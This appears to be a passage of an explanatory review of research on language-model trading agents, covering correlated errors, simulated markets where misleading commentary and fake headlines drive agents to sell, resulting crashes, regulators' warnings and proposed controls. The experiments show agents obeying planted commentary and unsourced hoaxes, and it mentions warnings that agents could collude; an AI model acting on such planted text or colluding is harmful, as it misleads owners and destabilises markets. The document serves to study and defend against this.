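Here a is the agent's order, G is the gap, λ is how much the agent typically buys per dollar of underpricing, and r is the remainder. Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, and an agent has a λ of 1.25. The gap is $20, so the corrective part of its order is 25 shares. If it buys 31, the remainder is 6, perhaps because the price has been rising. Independent remainders cancel out in a large crowd, but correlated remainders persist for the same reason that shared forecast errors do.

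Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 situations, which varied in gap, price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model, removed the part explained by the gap, and compared what remained for each pair of models. Their figures imply an average correlation of about 0.48, so an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

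The correlation was higher among more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.001) or with users' ratings (p = 0.001). Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

These p-values overstate the evidence. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model belongs to six of them, so the pairs aren't independent. A single weak model that answered erratically would lower the correlation in all six of its pairs.

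The remainder also isn't necessarily a mistake. A sensible trader may respond to an analyst's view as well as to the gap, so two models that both read the situation well will have correlated remainders. A weak model's remainder contains more random variation, which lowers its correlation with any other model's. Capable models could therefore look more alike only because they are less erratic. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that remainders can reflect good reasoning, but their test doesn't separate it from shared error.

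The finding about companies is weaker still. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. Kim and colleagues' much larger comparison did find more agreement between models from the same company.

Using models from the same company is also different from using the same model. Begin and colleagues found that copies of one model shared more errors than different models did. Ross and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because they averaged each model's answers and never compared its copies with one another. They conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of correlation. That may be true of a market that already uses many models, but a market where nearly everyone uses the same model could still benefit from adding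 others.

### Accurate signals and misleading commentary

Ross and colleagues then built a market for one asset, with noise traders, which trade at random, and agents that all ran on the same model. The asset's fundamental value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Agents saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value. The price stayed closer to fundamental value as agents replaced more of the noise traders. This held for all three models, with five runs per condition.

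The model that traded most aggressively did best:

| Model | Shares bought per dollar of underpricing | Remaining price error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The least capable of the three models therefore produced the most accurate price. The market's rules explain why. In each round the price moves by δ times the average order, so if every agent's order is just λ times the gap, the new gap is (1 − δλ) times the old one. With δ at 0.2, Gemini's agents would close 30 per cent of the gap each round and Sonnet's 23 per cent. But if orders are large enough to push δλ above 1, the price overshoots, and if δλ is above 2, the swings grow. A model that stabilises a deep market could therefore destabilise a thin one, because each order moves the price further there.

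In the last experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed and generic, all three models still kept the price closer to fundamental value than noise traders did. When all eight pieces claimed that the value estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The agents' orders always pushed the price in the right direction under neutral commentary, but under the misleading commentary they did so only 68 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet.

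The size of the error is hard to interpret. Ross and colleagues describe the baseline as a market of noise traders alone. If the price started at 100, random trading would leave it off by at least 10 on average, because the value spends a third of the time at 120 and a third at 90. An error five to seven times that large would be 50 to 70. But agents that fully accepted the commentary would push the price only 26 to 31 below the true value on average. Either the agents kept selling well past the level the commentary implied, or the baseline actually used was smaller, such as the error under neutral commentary.

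The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment can't show whether they believed the estimate or just followed the instruction. Most of Hansen and Lee's models likewise followed a recommendation in the prompt. A better test would give agents the estimate without the instruction and ask each one what it thinks the asset is worth. Each condition had only three runs, too few to show reliably that Sonnet was easier to mislead than Haiku.

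None of these markets directly tested the claim in the paper's title. The evidence that capable models act alike comes from the 64 situations, and the evidence of harm comes from markets where every agent used the same model and read the same misleading text. Weaker models might have followed that text just as closely.

### From one headline to a crash

A wrong price leads to a crash only if many agents sell within a short time and other traders can't or won't buy that much at the current price. Wang and Saxena simulated this sequence using decisions they collected from GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

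Different models tended to sell on the same bad news. DeepSeek, Gemini and Luna each managed 300 shares and saw recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time, nearly always the whole position. All three also sold every time they saw a fake press release that had wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the chip maker Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000.

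The models did not fall for every hoax. Luna almost always held its shares after a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation. Gemini often recognised a famous false 2013 tweet about an attack on the White House, but apparently only because it remembered the hoax. When the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", Gemini sold 96 per cent of the time.

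**The sales arrive faster than buyers can absorb them.** In the simulated market, the share was worth $100 and each agent made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price fell below $100. Steady selling therefore pushes the price down by roughly

selling rate / 80.

A seller who spreads 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which lowers the price by about $2.50. If 400 agents together sell the same number of shares in four minutes, they sell 500 a second, and the price falls by about $6.25.

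**Volatility reduces liquidity.** The actual fall was larger, about $9.60, probably because some orders arrived close together and each one moved the price more as the market became volatile. Wang and Saxena made liquidity fall with volatility because buyers had withdrawn in the same way during the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered within the hour. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the fake headline caused a fall of at least 5 per cent in 93 per cent of runs when volatility reduced liquidity, and in none when it did not.

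**Falling prices cause more selling.** The agents' reactions to prices differed much more than their reactions to the headline. Luna never traded on price alone. DeepSeek often sold after large falls if its position was already losing money, which is the opposite of the disposition effect. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold. The table shows the deepest fall, averaged over 50 runs, with 400 agents:

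| Shock | No agents (%) | Luna (%) | DeepSeek (%) | Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Large seller, no headline | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Crash like that of 2010 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 17.3 | 10.8 |

Mixing the three models reduced the last DeepSeek figure from 17.3 to 12.8 per cent, because a third of the agents no longer sold on price. It did not prevent the headline crash, which still happened in every run with 400 agents. Mixing models helps only if they react differently to the event.

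**Rules force further sales.** Automatic stop-losses produced the worst results. When every agent had one at 3 per cent, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price falling by more than half. The first sales pushed the price past other agents' limits, and their sales triggered still more. Stop-losses would have helped the DXAP fleet, but most of its positions were on paper, so selling them could not move the price. A stop-loss can protect one trader but be dangerous when hundreds of traders hold the same asset and have the same limit. Liquidation has a similar effect because it also turns a fall in price into a sale.

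These simulated crashes rest on strong assumptions. Every agent held the same share, and the headline reached nearly all of them but hardly affected anyone else. The models could not search for a second report before selling, though many real agents could. The results also depended on timing. When each agent had its own decision interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 per cent of headline runs, though 600 did so in 97 per cent.

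### Which steps have happened in real markets

Most of this sequence has happened with people or older algorithms, but for language models the evidence on the later steps comes only from simulation and theory:

| Step | People or older algorithms | Language model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Many traders act on one signal | Observed after the false 2013 tweet | Observed in DX Terminal Pro, with causes unclear |
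| They sell at the same time | Observed in 2010 and 2013 | Observed in DX Terminal Pro, in waves of selling |
| Liquidity thins and the price collapses | Observed in 2010 | Simulated only |
| Forced selling deepens the fall | Observed among hedge funds | Simulated only |
| The damage spreads to other institutions | Observed in past financial crises | Theory only |

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) notes that many hedge funds use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in government bonds. According to the Bank's market contacts, funds that cut their borrowing helped to push up French bond yields. The effects on other markets were limited, so shared strategies and forced selling don't always lead to a wider crisis.

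In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, present a mathematical theory. They treat a shared base model as a risk that a financial system cannot diversify away, because a fault in the model reaches every firm at once.

Nagaraj and Lee add that agents can move together even without a shared model if they defer to one another. In the standard model, each agent adds a fraction d of the group's average reaction to its own, which multiplies a common shock by 1/(1 − d). If d is 0.5, the shock doubles. If stress makes the agents more deferential and d rises to 0.8, the shock grows to five times its original size. Using different base models would not prevent this. But Hansen and Lee's agents mostly ignored other traders, so it is unclear whether real agents would defer. Nagaraj and Lee state that all their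 numbers are illustrative and that they have not fitted the theory to any market.

### How much trading the agents do

The clearest figure on adoption is from the American broker Robinhood, which reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. That figure doesn't measure how much the accounts trade. If each held $30,000, as in the simulation, together they would hold about $4.5 billion, a tiny part of an American share market worth tens of trillions.

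A small total could still matter for a single share. In a simulated market five times as deep, 1,500 agents, equal to just 1 per cent of Robinhood's agent accounts, caused a crash in every headline run. To do the same in a real market, they would all have to hold the same share and react like the same model, which is most plausible for a small company popular with individual investors.

Professional firms seem more cautious. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. None of these figures gives language models' share of trading volume, which a regulator would most need to know.

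### What authorities and economists say

Concern about traders using the same models predates most of these experiments. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named correlated markets and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI in finance. Ross and colleagues also cite a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which warns that similar models could make firms' behaviour more uniform and harder to supervise.

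The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI systems with similar data and goals could all decide to leave a market at the same time, so a crisis that once took days might take minutes. They want authorities to have their own AI systems and emergency lending that starts automatically.

Bank of England officials have voiced more concern about AI in financial markets over about a year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In April 2026 Breeden still saw no systemic risk from the way firms were using advanced AI, but expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). By November, Hall was warning that trading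 agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee's assessment that month examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information. These are warnings about what could happen, and none identifies a market crash that language models have already caused.

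In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether the agents make correlated decisions.

In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. They plan to compare the models with rule-based traders, look for the causes of correlated behaviour, and test ways to reduce it.

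### Proposed measures and their problems

Ross and colleagues suggest that regulators could require firms to disclose which models they use, and could test how similarly those models behave. Disclosure alone would reveal heavy dependence on one model, but it could also give false reassurance, because a market split evenly between Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini would look diverse even though all three sold on the same headline. Testing models on the same situations would reveal this similarity, although the results might not hold for agents with different prompts and tools.

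Nagaraj and Lee argue that authorities must limit dependence on any one base model in advance, because monitoring can't remove the shared risk. Their proof assumes that the harm is irreversible and that no check can intercept it in time. Those assumptions may fit a cyberattack better than a four-minute wave of selling. Limits could also push some firms towards worse models, and each firm has a reason to choose the best model even if more variety would make the market safer.

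Britain has a regime for overseeing critical suppliers to the financial system, which could cover AI companies. The Treasury had not designated any supplier by April 2026, when a parliamentary committee was pressing it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The regime addresses service failures and disruptions, so it might not cover a model that works normally but gives thousands of traders the same bad advice.

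**Trading halts.** Breeden has raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. American exchanges already pause trading in a large share if its price stays at the edge of a 5 per cent band for 15 seconds. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, this pause never started after the fake headline. The band follows the average price of the previous five minutes, so it moved down with the price. Controls on the agents worked better, as the results with 400 DeepSeek agents show:

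| Measure | Deepest fall after fake headline (%) | After large seller (%) | In crash like 2010 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Existing exchange pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Second source required for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Agent stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Agents' orders freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The agent in the fourth row keeps its shares after the loss, whereas a stop-loss would sell them. The freeze in the last row lasts ten minutes and takes effect without waiting for the model. But the agents' ordinary trading can trigger it. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

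When the simulated value of the share fell by 8 per cent, agents without controls pushed the price another 10 to 11 per cent below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had held on. This is evidence against the objection that a freeze would hurt investors by keeping them from selling a share whose value has fallen. But the first agents to sell can still do better than those that hold, so an owner may not want to restrict her own agent unless all the others are restricted too.

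Existing rules cover part of this. American brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders. These rules apply to each customer or firm separately, so an agent's order to sell $30,000 of shares would pass almost any such check, even if 400 other agents were sending the same order.

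Breeden also suggests giving agents goals that take account of public policy, such as avoiding worsening a crash. This could conflict with the interests of an owner who wants her agent to sell first. Random delays or smaller orders would require less from the model. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash after the headline, but 400 still did in every run.
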